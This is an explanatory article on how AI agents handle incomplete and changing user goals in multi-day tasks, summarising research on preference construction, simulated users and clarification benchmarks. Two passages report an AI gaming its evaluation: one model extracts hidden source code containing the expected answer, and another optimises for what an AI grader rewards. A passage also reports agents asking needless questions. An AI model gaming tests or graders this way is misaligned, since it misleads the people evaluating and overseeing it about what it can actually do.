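# Underspecified and shifting goals in multi-day tasks delegated to AI agents

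## What it means to hand an AI agent a goal for several days

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites, with little supervision. People first gave agents tasks that took a few minutes. As of late 2026, they also give them projects that run for hours or days, and the initial request is usually incomplete. Users leave out things the agent needs to know, think of new requirements when they see the first results, and sometimes take back what they asked for. Researchers have recently begun to study how agents should deal with this and what counts as a good result when the request has changed, with most of the work dating from 2026.

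An action is one step that the agent takes with a tool, such as opening a file, running a program or filling in a web form. The result comes back as text or an image, and the agent's language model (a program that produces text in response to text) chooses the next action based on what it has received so far. The trajectory is the whole sequence on one task, from the request to the last action. If the same agent attempts the same task several times, its trajectories and results can differ.

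In a hypothetical example, a museum director asks an agent to build an online ticket shop in three days, with timed tickets, card payment, a calendar view and a birth-date field. On day two, after seeing a draft, she asks for group bookings and wheelchair slots and drops the calendar view. On day three she drops the birth-date field on legal advice, so two of the four features she first requested remain.

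If the director had discussed the shop with a chatbot, she would have read each reply as it came and could have corrected a wrong turn with one line. In *LHAW*, a test of how agents cope with missing information, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) contrast that kind of exchange with what they call a long-horizon workflow, a task of dozens to hundreds of successive actions over several stages. The agent can ask a person questions during the task, but each question interrupts that person and may halt the work until the answer comes, and too many questions wear down the user's trust.

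An agent can also create extra work by saying nothing. Suppose it decides on the first morning that one order holds one ticket. The database, payment page and confirmation email will all depend on that decision by the time the director opens the draft, so adding the group bookings she wants will mean changing all three.

### How long agents now work alone

The newest figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Before the update, METR had marked values above 16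 hours as unreliable on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times for the newer, longer tasks are mostly estimates.

METR treats these figures as measures of task difficulty, not of how long an agent runs. A 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so an agent may do a week of human work in far less than a week. The estimates are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

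A new kind of product, the persistent agent, can stretch work over days because it keeps going after the user closes the app. OpenAI introduced Dots, each with its own cloud computer and browser, on 29 September 2026, shortly after Meta launched its agent Muse. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) puts Google's Gemini Spark in the same class, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) adds xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. A user can give a Dot a project and leave, and the Dot keeps the context between sessions. Spark can also maintain documents or calendars under ongoing instructions. These instructions have no delivery date, so the user's wishes and outside circumstances have more time to change and make them outdated.

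METR's main task suite leaves out underspecified and shifting goals. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and concedes that most jobs are not like that. Lee observes that goals in real workplaces may evolve while people work on a project.

Inside AI companies the figures are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and author Ramez Naam, uses a stricter standard and calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raised the figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap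 with METR's chart arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled outsiders, and a specialist in the field may need as little as a tenth of that time. Naam's adjustment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from unclear goals, because it combines them with impossible tasks and broken tools.

### Judging a reply and judging a result

A chatbot's reply is easy to judge on its own. Someone reads the question and the answer and says whether the answer helped, and much of chatbot training relies on such ratings.

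Outcome-based helpfulness means judging an agent by the result of the whole task. Rating each step would miss why the museum director delegated the work. Her agent may send a clear and courteous progress note on day two and still deliver a shop that sells the eleven o'clock slot twice. It may also fail forty times at the payment page before producing one that works.

A result can be judged only against a goal. When an AI agent answers a question, the reader can judge the answer against the question right above it. But if an agent spends several days building an online shop and leaves out a calendar view, the omission could be a defect or exactly what the user wanted, and inspecting the shop won't show which.

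Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, avoid this problem by fixing the goal beforehand. In SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real software repairs that Pu and colleagues build on, a repair succeeds if certain tests that failed before it now pass and certain tests that passed before still pass. Where no such tests exist, evaluators ask the people who would use the work to judge it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group applies to its employees. METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

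Training an agent with a grader that stands in for the user can also lead it away from what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because an agent that learns from a grader learns to produce what the grader rewards.

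Suppose the agent delivers the museum's shop on day three, complete by the director's latest requests. Judged by her first message, the shop has only two of the four features she asked for, and the group bookings and wheelchair slots she added later earn no credit. There is more than one defensible answer to which list should count.

### Five situations that look alike

An agent can end up with the wrong shop because the request was unclear, the director's wishes changed, or something happened outside the museum. These cases differ in where the correct answer is when the work begins. The museum cases in the table that go beyond the story above are also invented.

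| Situation | In the museum's case | Where the answer is on day one |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several readings | "Timed tickets" could fix the hour of arrival only, or the hour of departure too | With the director, who means one of them |
| The user leaves a requirement unsaid | Sales must flow into the museum's accounting software, which the director thinks too obvious to mention | With the director, and perhaps in the museum's files |
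| The user has not yet formed the requirement | The thought of wheelchair slots first comes to the director as she looks at the draft | Nowhere |
| The user changes a stated requirement | The director drops the calendar view | In the request, until she drops it |
| The world makes the request obsolete | The card-payment company shuts down the service on which the shop relies | Nowhere, or with outsiders who know what is coming |

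Pu and colleagues distinguish semantic ambiguity, where a request has several readings that each lead to a different but potentially complete answer, from underspecification, where a request lacks something critical that the agent must acquire to succeed. An underspecified request can still look complete. If someone means "find me all users between the ages of 18 and 34" but writes "find me all users", an agent will carry out the shorter request with no sign that anything is wrong. Pu and colleagues filter such cases out of their test set because removing the detail produces a new task rather than one with missing information, but real users still write requests like this.

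A requirement the user left unstated and one she had not yet formed can reach the agent in the same words. On day two the director writes that she wants group bookings. The museum may have taken school parties by telephone for years, and she may have forgotten to mention them. This is late disclosure, in which a person states an existing requirement only after work has begun. A well-aimed question on the first morning would have brought it out. Or she may never have thought about groups until the draft showed her a form for one visitor at a time. This is preference construction, which is common when people see a first result, and the same question might have drawn a puzzled "no". Judging whether the agent should have asked earlier requires finding out what the director already knew.

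Goal change is a broader category than either. It means that the user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement after work has begun, whatever the reason, so the group bookings are a goal change under both histories. The calendar view is a clearer case because the director wanted it when she asked for it and later decided against it. An agent that spent the first day building it did nothing wrong, and asking her that day what she wanted would not have avoided the work. From day two, the agent must stop following the original instruction, even though that instruction is still in its trajectory.

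The birth-date field belongs with the calendar view, not with changes in the world. Although a lawyer's advice prompted it, the legal position was the same on the first morning, unless the law happened to change that week. The director learned of it later and then told the agent. When circumstances do change, the user may not tell the agent, because the user has not heard. Shivam gives small examples, such as a website that changes its layout or a product that goes out of stock, and a larger one, Amazon blocking Muse from its marketplace. Anyone who had asked Muse to buy something there now had an instruction that the agent could not carry out, though they had not changed their mind. In such cases the agent may be the first to find out.

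Apart from these five situations, an agent can fail a goal that was clear from the start and never changed. For example, the director wants timed tickets throughout, and the agent delivers tickets without entry times. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long trajectory the software that runs the agent may condense the earlier steps into a summary. If the summary omits the entry times, the later steps proceed without them. An agent can also stray without forgetting anything. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found the model exploiting the test set-up instead of solving the tasks as intended, even though the instructions had stayed the same. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

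Losing a goal and missing a change to it can both look like carelessness, but they are different mistakes. An agent still polishing the calendar view on day three has missed the director's correction and is still following her first request. If it delivers tickets without entry times, it has lost a requirement that she set on the first day and never withdrew.

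## Why users learn what they want while the work is under way

When the museum director asks for wheelchair slots on day two, the agent may not have missed anything, because she may not have wanted them until then. Decision researchers have long doubted that people have a complete set of preferences in advance. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes a view that emerged from some two decades of experiments, that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Part of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which someone may, for example, choose poster A over poster B, yet name a higher price for B when a researcher asks what each is worth. Both questions ask which poster the person values more, so a stored preference should give the same ranking both times. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if its order depends on the method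 of asking.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies a 1991 argument by Baruch Fischhoff to AI agents, summarising it as the claim that people form preferences from what they encounter and learn, rather than retrieving ones they already have. Research on design extends the idea from choosing to making. Donald Schön described how designers learn from their own drafts, which show them possibilities they had not planned and things they turn out not to want. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, writing about planning in 1973, called some problems "wicked". *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such problems change as people try to solve them, so a planner cannot finish stating the problem before starting on the solution.

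This puts an agent in an awkward position, because asking users what they want can create a preference, and so can showing them a draft.

### Models of a user who is still deciding

Researchers testing how assistants deal with undecided people need to be able to check what the user wants at any moment. They therefore use simulated users, which are language models that play the user under fixed rules.

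Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, write the user's wishes at turn t of a conversation as a set Iₜ, which grows by one rule:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ { i ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, i) = 1 }

Here rₜ is the assistant's reply, and R(Iₜ) holds the refinements within reach, which are more specific wishes that the user could adopt but has not yet formed. The function φ equals 1 if the reply engages refinement i, either by asking about it directly or by showing something that satisfies it. If no refinement scores 1, the set does not change. For example, a user who wants a pet in her poem may have "a cat" within reach. Until a reply brings up cats, she can only suggest trying another pet, and asking her which pet she wants does not help.

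For the museum, I₀ contains the director's four requests: timed tickets, card payment, the calendar view and the birth-date field. Suppose group bookings and wheelchair slots are both within reach as refinements of timed tickets. If the agent asks whether the shop should do anything else, it mentions neither, so φ is 0 for both and I₁ equals I₀. If it asks whether to keep some time slots for wheelchair users, φ is 1 for that refinement, and the director can request it from then on. The draft with a form for one visitor is a harder case, because it neither asks about groups nor provides for them. Kim and colleagues have an extra rule for such near misses. Each one adds to a score, and when the score passes a random threshold, the wish moves one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. At the emerging stage the director might ask for "something for bigger parties,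 maybe", and she can write "group bookings" only once the wish is discovered.

Then she drops the calendar view, and the model can't represent the change because its rule only adds to the set of wishes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore users who abandon a wish. Their simulated users also have an end goal from the start. To create that goal, they take a finished story, article or drawing, have a language model list the requirements it meets, and then make the list vaguer level by level. Because the assistant can only bring up what the user is already disposed to want, they say they study how users discover wishes, not how they construct them.

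Even so, the kind of reply mattered in their tests. Before any special training, they instructed two small models to help users discover what they wanted. Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

In CoPref, Saracay and colleagues' own model, the preference state Sₜ contains only the features on which the user has formed an opinion by turn t. How a feature is added depends on its type, using a classification borrowed from the economics of information. A question is enough to add a *search* feature, such as price. An *experience* feature needs an example, because the shopper knows what she likes when she sees it. A *credence* feature, such as whether a fabric should be viscose or lyocell, needs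 an explanation. The birth-date field may be a credence feature for the director, who can't judge whether to collect birth dates until someone explains the law on personal data.

In a test of the scheme, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, a participant saw a question and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature had the same type for everyone, so an agent can't use a fixed table to decide which features to ask about and which to show. The measure of success was lenient, though, because any non-empty answer counted, and some people will type something when a researcher asks a second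 time.

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of online shopping and travel booking, distinguishes four kinds of preference. The user may have a firm preference that she reveals only when the agent asks (hard underspecification), or one she would compromise on (soft underspecification). She may want something unavailable, such as a colour that is out of stock, and accept a second choice once the agent reports the problem. The agent may also trigger a preference by showing her something. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates can't ask for them, but may want them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

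| Model | What the simulated user can say | What brings a new preference | Can she give one up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoverLLM, by Kim and colleagues | Discovered wishes, and emerging ones vaguely | A reply that asks about the refinement or shows it, or enough near misses | No |
| CoPref, by Saracay and colleagues | Opinions on features in her preference state | A question, example or explanation, whichever suits the feature | No |
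| *ACCORD* | Her goal and, in answer to questions, her settled preferences | The agent's mention of the exact attribute | Only for a prescribed second choice |

In none of the three can the director drop the calendar view simply because she has seen it and dislikes it.

### How agents fare with undecided users

Saracay and colleagues turned CoPref into a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real customer's record, and the target is the last item the customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, judging only by the features in her final preference state. A run succeeds if she picks the target, so the agent can find the right item and still fail if she doesn't recognise it.

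Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94.3% of cases when it was given every preference at the start, but in 27.6% when it had to develop the preferences in conversation. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three domains. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when the simulated shoppers could answer a question on any feature, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, scored higher in the second condition, at about 36%. It typically used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said clearly.

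All the models asked questions and showed items, but none explained technical features unprompted, so shoppers never formed preferences about credence features, which they couldn't judge without an explanation. The items shown often taught shoppers little because the models described them using the features shoppers had already named. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

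These scores measure how much worse an agent does if its users are undecided in this way, but they can't show how many people are. The researchers assigned the feature types from purchase statistics. The language model that interpreted the agents' messages correctly identified the features in a question only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have received no credit.

The *ACCORD* results support this. On the shopping tasks, the five models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm wishes that a question could bring out, but between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered preferences. The low scores follow partly from the rules, because the simulated shopper deflects general questions and never thinks of the feature on her own. They are also based on only about 35 triggered preferences in 100 shopping scenarios. In travel booking, where the agent chooses among some 14 options for each booking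 instead of more than a million products, scores on triggered preferences were mostly much higher, probably because the agent was more likely to mention the right attribute. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest for every model in both settings, but in travel booking Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on unavailable preferences. Telling the models to decide before each step whether they were uncertain about the user's wishes did not consistently help. Most of these models now have stronger successors, so the absolute scores are dated.

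### What real users do

A simulated user has only the preferences that researchers wrote for her. The largest body of evidence on real users comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 requests, in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers had chosen to install a tool that logs such sessions. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after roughly 46% of requests. Including interruptions, the share is 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

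A developer who pushes back may still have the same goal. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort the sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting details while the goal stays the same. "Mind changers", who change the goal mid-session, made up 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the others. In one such session, a developer first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

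These labels are rough. Each session gets only one, so a nitpicker's session may contain a small change of goal, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value. Early adopters dominate the sample, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own project. Users who gave up and threw everything away don't appear at all. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so these developers were mostly steering an agent closely, unlike someone who hands over a ticket shop for three days.

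Claude Code can submit a plan before it changes any files. Plan submissions make up 0.1% of all tool calls in the data, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. Developers evidently react when they see a plan, but it could just as well remind them of an old requirement as give them a new idea.

In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people aged 20 to 27 each design two interfaces, one for planning a trip and one for moving to a new city. In sessions of about an hour, participants thought aloud while using a chatbot, a notepad, a drawing canvas and a program that turns descriptions into mock-ups. All 12 set out their goals in phases, starting from a basic aim, looking at the results and then asking for changes. "After I see something, I might have different ide," one of them said. The task encourages this, since hardly anyone would come to the study with a finished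 design in mind, and a sample of 12 young people can't show how common it is elsewhere.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding that is harder to explain as people forgetting what they wanted. The researchers gave nine professionals who work with language models a tool for checking the models' outputs. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and wrote down criteria for a good one. They needed criteria to grade, but grading gave them new criteria, and they sometimes went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The outputs had stayed the same, so the graders' standard had changed, or at least their grasp of it. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person happened to see. People may hold firmer standards for a product they know well, though, and the researchers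 supplied the task in this study because the participants' own data might have been confidential.

### Did they know all along?

A sceptic can accept these observations and still argue that most changes happen because users are late to mention what they already wanted, so better questions at the start would prevent most of the problems.

Some of the evidence favours the sceptic. In the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, nitpickers with a steady goal made up 36.7% and mind changers 4.6%. Since the agent rarely asked questions, nobody knows how many corrections good ones would have prevented. The sweater study counts against a strong version of the sceptic's view, because its participants were asked directly about each feature and none could answer every question. But a sweater is a minor purchase. A director who has run a museum for years probably has settled views on school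 parties, but fewer on how an online form should handle them.

Asking users afterwards won't settle whether they wanted something before the work began. Fourati and colleagues point out that users may adopt a priority that the system introduced and later experience it as their own. Records from before the work are better evidence. If the museum's telephone log shows thirty school parties a term, the need for group bookings existed before the draft did, whatever the director remembers. Slovic's work suggests a second test, which is to ask people the same specific question in two equivalent ways before they see any draft. If their preference is settled, they should give the same answer both times.

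Fourati and colleagues suggest looking for path dependence. Researchers could show groups of people with similar initial requests different but equally plausible sequences of drafts. The groups should end with similar requirements if the drafts only bring out settled wishes, and with different ones if the drafts help to form those wishes. They caution that no single sign is enough, because poor articulation, ordinary learning and unstable preferences can all produce similar patterns.

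In a more practical experiment, the agent would ask one group of users thorough questions at the start and show another group a rough early draft, and researchers would count the changes each group requested later. If the group that was questioned requested few changes, that would support the sceptic. Baumann and colleagues could not make this comparison because they observed sessions without varying what the agent did first.

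### Whether some goals can exist before the work

Fourati and colleagues argue that some goals can't exist before the interaction that produces them, and that AI can't do such work without the person, however capable it becomes. They use "target" to mean whatever determines what counts as success at a given time. They write Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ), where G is the target, H is the history of drafts, reactions and revisions so far, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into the next target. It may therefore be impossible to work out the later target from the first one, whereas on the usual view the target stays fixed and the interaction improves the product.

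They distinguish three degrees to which an exchange can shape a user's target. The target is *revealed* when the exchange puts an existing wish into words, which includes late disclosure. It is *refined* when a vague aim gains concrete criteria but keeps its direction, and *constituted* when the exchange forms or replaces the standard itself. In their example, someone asks for an image of a modern coffee shop and realises, on seeing the results, that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café. The argument doesn't apply to much work, such as transcribing a recording or formatting references, where the target is clear enough to hand over completely.

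One objection is that the preference for the café existed all along. Fourati and colleagues accept this for revealed targets but not for constituted ones, such as that of a designer who starts out aiming for visual elegance and switches to accessibility after exploring alternatives. A sceptic could reply that the designer had always cared about accessibility but had not thought of it. The example fits both explanations, and the paper offers a theoretical argument without an experiment, so deciding between the explanations still depends on the tests above.

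A second objection is that even if users' goals develop during the work, a very capable system could predict where they will end up. Fourati and colleagues answer that small errors would build up over a long exchange, and that some exchanges have no fixed endpoint. They argue that even a correct prediction might fail. If a system suggests the neighbourhood café at once, the user may reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have led her to want it. This is plausible, but people also often accept a good suggestion immediately.

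Suppose the system adds an explanation that convinces her. Fourati and colleagues reply that the explanation now forms the target, so the joint process has shrunk to a single exchange rather than disappeared. But if reading one persuasive message counts as taking part, then a director who receives a finished shop with a good covering note on day one, and approves it, has taken part too. Most people would call that automation. The argument supports only the modest conclusion that the user must come to endorse the result, not that she has to be involved for days.

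It does show why an agent's choice of drafts matters. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which a system shows so few possibilities that different people's goals converge. They accept that an agent will always have some influence, and use "manipulation" only for steering that undermines a person's ability to notice, contest or redirect it. An agent can narrow the options without intending to manipulate anyone. If every draft the director sees sells one ticket at a time, her silence about group sales is weak evidence that she doesn't want them.

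## Finding what an instruction leaves out

An agent can ask the museum director about a missing detail only if it notices that the detail is missing, and an incomplete request rarely stops the agent from continuing. If the director asks for timed tickets without giving the number of visitors per time slot, the agent can enter 50 and build a working ticket shop. Nothing in the shop marks the 50 as a guess, and the director may find out only when the galleries are too full.

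An agent can catch such a guess by listing the decisions its next steps require and checking where each value comes from. Card payment comes from the director's request, and the museum's address is probably in its files. The number 50 comes from neither, so the agent has made it up. It then has to judge whether a wrong value would matter, since every request leaves out many details that make no difference.

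### Four kinds of missing information

Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 office tasks and sorted the missing information into four kinds. A *goal* gap leaves the deliverable or the standard of success unclear. A *constraint* gap leaves out a rule, limit or method. With an *input* gap, the agent doesn't know which file, data source or system to use. With a *context* gap, it lacks background knowledge, such as what a word means inside the organisation.

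To rank the gaps, they give each piece of information two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly a wrong value would harm the result. Guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right value by itself. The two combine as follows:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The museum entries in the table, and all the scores, are hypothetical.

| Gap | Example from Pu and colleagues | In the museum's case | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
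|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary", with no reader or length | Whether to deliver a test version or open the shop to the public | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constraint | "List top customers", by revenue or by number of orders | How many visitors each time slot admits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset", with no name or location | Where the current ticket prices are | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
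| Context | "Send the report to the team", with no team named | Which visitors the museum counts as "concessions" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A wrong slot size would overfill the galleries, and no file contains the right one, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The ticket prices are just as critical, but the agent may find them in the museum's files, so their priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The colour of a button has a criticality of 0, so its priority is 0 however hard it is to guess. An agent that can settle only one gap should settle the slot size.

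The formula can rank only the gaps someone has already found. In *LHAW*, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigns the scores while reading the complete task. An agent doing the task sees only the incomplete request, so it must think of the slot size before it can score it.

### What agents do when information disappears

Pu and colleagues use these scores to choose what to remove from complete tasks. The tasks come from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany. In MCP-Atlas, agents combine many online tools and data services, while TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm. In one office task, the agent must calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version still names both files and the result's column headings, but omits the instruction to calculate the earnings.

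Pu and colleagues then run an agent on each shortened task three times and compare where the attempts end. A gap is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempt succeeds but the end results differ, and *benign* if every attempt succeeds. They made 233 shortened versions of 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. They discarded the other 18, which had become different but complete tasks. The final benchmark has 285 versions across the three sources. They chose these versions to reach a target mix of the three classes, so their results can't show how often real requests contain harmful gaps.

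The classes also depend on the agent. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the software repairs labelled outcome-critical, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

The main score is pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 100% to 60.5% when one piece of information was missing and to 38.7% when two were. Giving it a tool to ask a simulated user questions raised those scores by 13.2 and 41.9 points, respectively. In the table, the number after each arrow is the score with that tool.

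| Model | Complete task | One piece missing | Two pieces missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% → 73.7% | 38.7% → 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% → 71.1% | 43.5% → 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% → 68.4% | 40.3% → 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% → 76.3% | 35.5% → 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% → 63.2% | 38.7% → 66.1% |

The scores of 100% arose because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts. It seems odd that Opus 4.5 ended with a higher score when two pieces were missing than when one was. Pu and colleagues suggest this is because the user has more to tell when more is missing. But the groups are small, with 38 and 62 versions, and each version comes from a different task, so differences between the tasks may explain the result.

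Pass@3 also rewards lucky guesses. *AM-Bench* (2026), which runs the same tasks in one complete and six incomplete conditions, gives the example of two agents with the same average success. One succeeds in one of three runs on every task, and the other succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks. Pass@3 would score the first 100% and the second 33%. The director gets only one ticket shop, so average success is more useful to her.

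The type of gap mattered too. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91.7% of tasks with a context gap and on 36.7% to 42.3% of those with other kinds of gap. Only about a dozen tasks had a context gap, though. In software repair, Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.3% of tasks with an input gap and 64.3% of those with a goal gap. That is plausible, because an agent can search a project for the right file but not for what the user wanted to achieve. The published results cover these five models, all of which now have successors.

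### Why a vague phrase can mislead more than an omission

Pu and colleagues compared three ways of hiding a detail on TheAgentCompany, using Gemini 3 Flash. The model's pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted the detail, 27.5% when they replaced it with a generic phrase, and 19.2% when they worded it vaguely.

One task asks the agent to colour a spreadsheet's header cells an exact sky blue and centre the values horizontally. When the centring detail is deleted, the instruction is to make sure all values "are in their cells", which is odd enough to raise a question. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", which reads like a finished instruction, so an agent may pick a blue and carry on. Pu and colleagues attribute the lower score to such confident wrong assumptions. The scores don't test this explanation, because they count failures without recording whether the agent noticed the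 gap.

A wrong guess about which server to restart may be harder to fix than a wrong guess about a shade of blue. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five set-ups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running software systems, modelled on real incidents. It varies how clear the instruction is while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction was unclear about the target. Hints about how much damage an action could do had little effect, which suggests that agents don't look much harder for gaps in an instruction when more is at stake.

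### Too many questions and too few

In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas and 81% of its attempts at software repairs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50% and 0%. Asking raised GPT-5.2's score on the software repairs by 22 points, enough to recover its score on the complete tasks. But a language model acting as judge found needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It judged that Gemini 3 Flash asked too few questions in 31% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 in 21%.

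Pu and colleagues describe these habits but don't establish their cause. The judge's definition of a needless question is one about a detail that is still in the request or that the agent could infer, so a model that over-asks is requesting information it could have found or worked out itself. A model that under-asks fills the gap with an assumption and proceeds as if the user had supplied it.

The prompt also has a large effect on how often agents ask questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the prompt described the user as waiting for questions in a live session, but 124 when it described a busy executive. In the main experiment, the prompt warned every agent that the task might lack critical information, which real users seldom do. The agents therefore probably asked more often than they would in ordinary use, such as the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues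 collected, where the agent rarely asked.

Requiring GPT-5.2 to write a plan first made it ask more often on TheAgentCompany, but did not make it better at telling which gaps mattered. It asked in 80% of attempts with a plan and 73% without. Most of the increase came from the benign tasks, where the share rose from 58% to 88%. On outcome-critical tasks, it rose only from 74% to 77%.

### Detecting, asking and using the answer

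An agent that fails a task with incomplete instructions may have missed the gap, asked a poor question or ignored a good answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, test these steps separately. They take 500 real software issues (bug reports or change requests) and have a language model shorten each one until a programmer could not solve it from the text. A second model, given the full issue, plays the user who wrote it.

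To test detection, the agent receives either the full or the shortened issue and is scored on whether it asks a question in its first three turns only when something is missing. An agent that never asks is right about half the time. With a prompt that merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 74% of cases and missed 44% of the incomplete issues. When the prompt called questions essential to success, its accuracy rose to 89%. Qwen 3 Coder, which repairs software about as well as Sonnet 4, never asked under any prompt. Under the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the complete issues, so its questions were almost no indication that anything was missing.

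A high rate of questions on incomplete requests is poor evidence that an agent detects missing information unless the test also includes complete requests. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when to clarify, was tested on both. Its agent asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and complete instructions combined. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy.

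To assess the agents' questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much the answers changed each agent's knowledge of the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder learned about the same amount, but Sonnet needed 4 questions on average and Qwen 6. Sonnet explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details the user didn't know, and Llama asked general questions, such as whether a workaround existed. Some other tests don't measure the quality of questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes words such as "black" or "leather" from half the requests in a simulated shop, then gives an agent that asks the entire original request. Because a careless question gets the same answer as a precise one, this tests only whether the agent notices that something is missing.

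The last step is using the answer. Here the agents were instructed to ask questions, because they almost never did otherwise. Answers raised the share of repaired issues by up to 74% compared with the same model working from the short version alone. With answers, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama reached 54%. Qwen sometimes got the location of the faulty file from the user and then searched the code for it anyway. It repaired 52.4% of the issues where it had asked for the location and 55.4% of the others. These are different issues, so asking may not have caused the gap, but the redundant searching shows that an agent can receive an answer without changing its plan.

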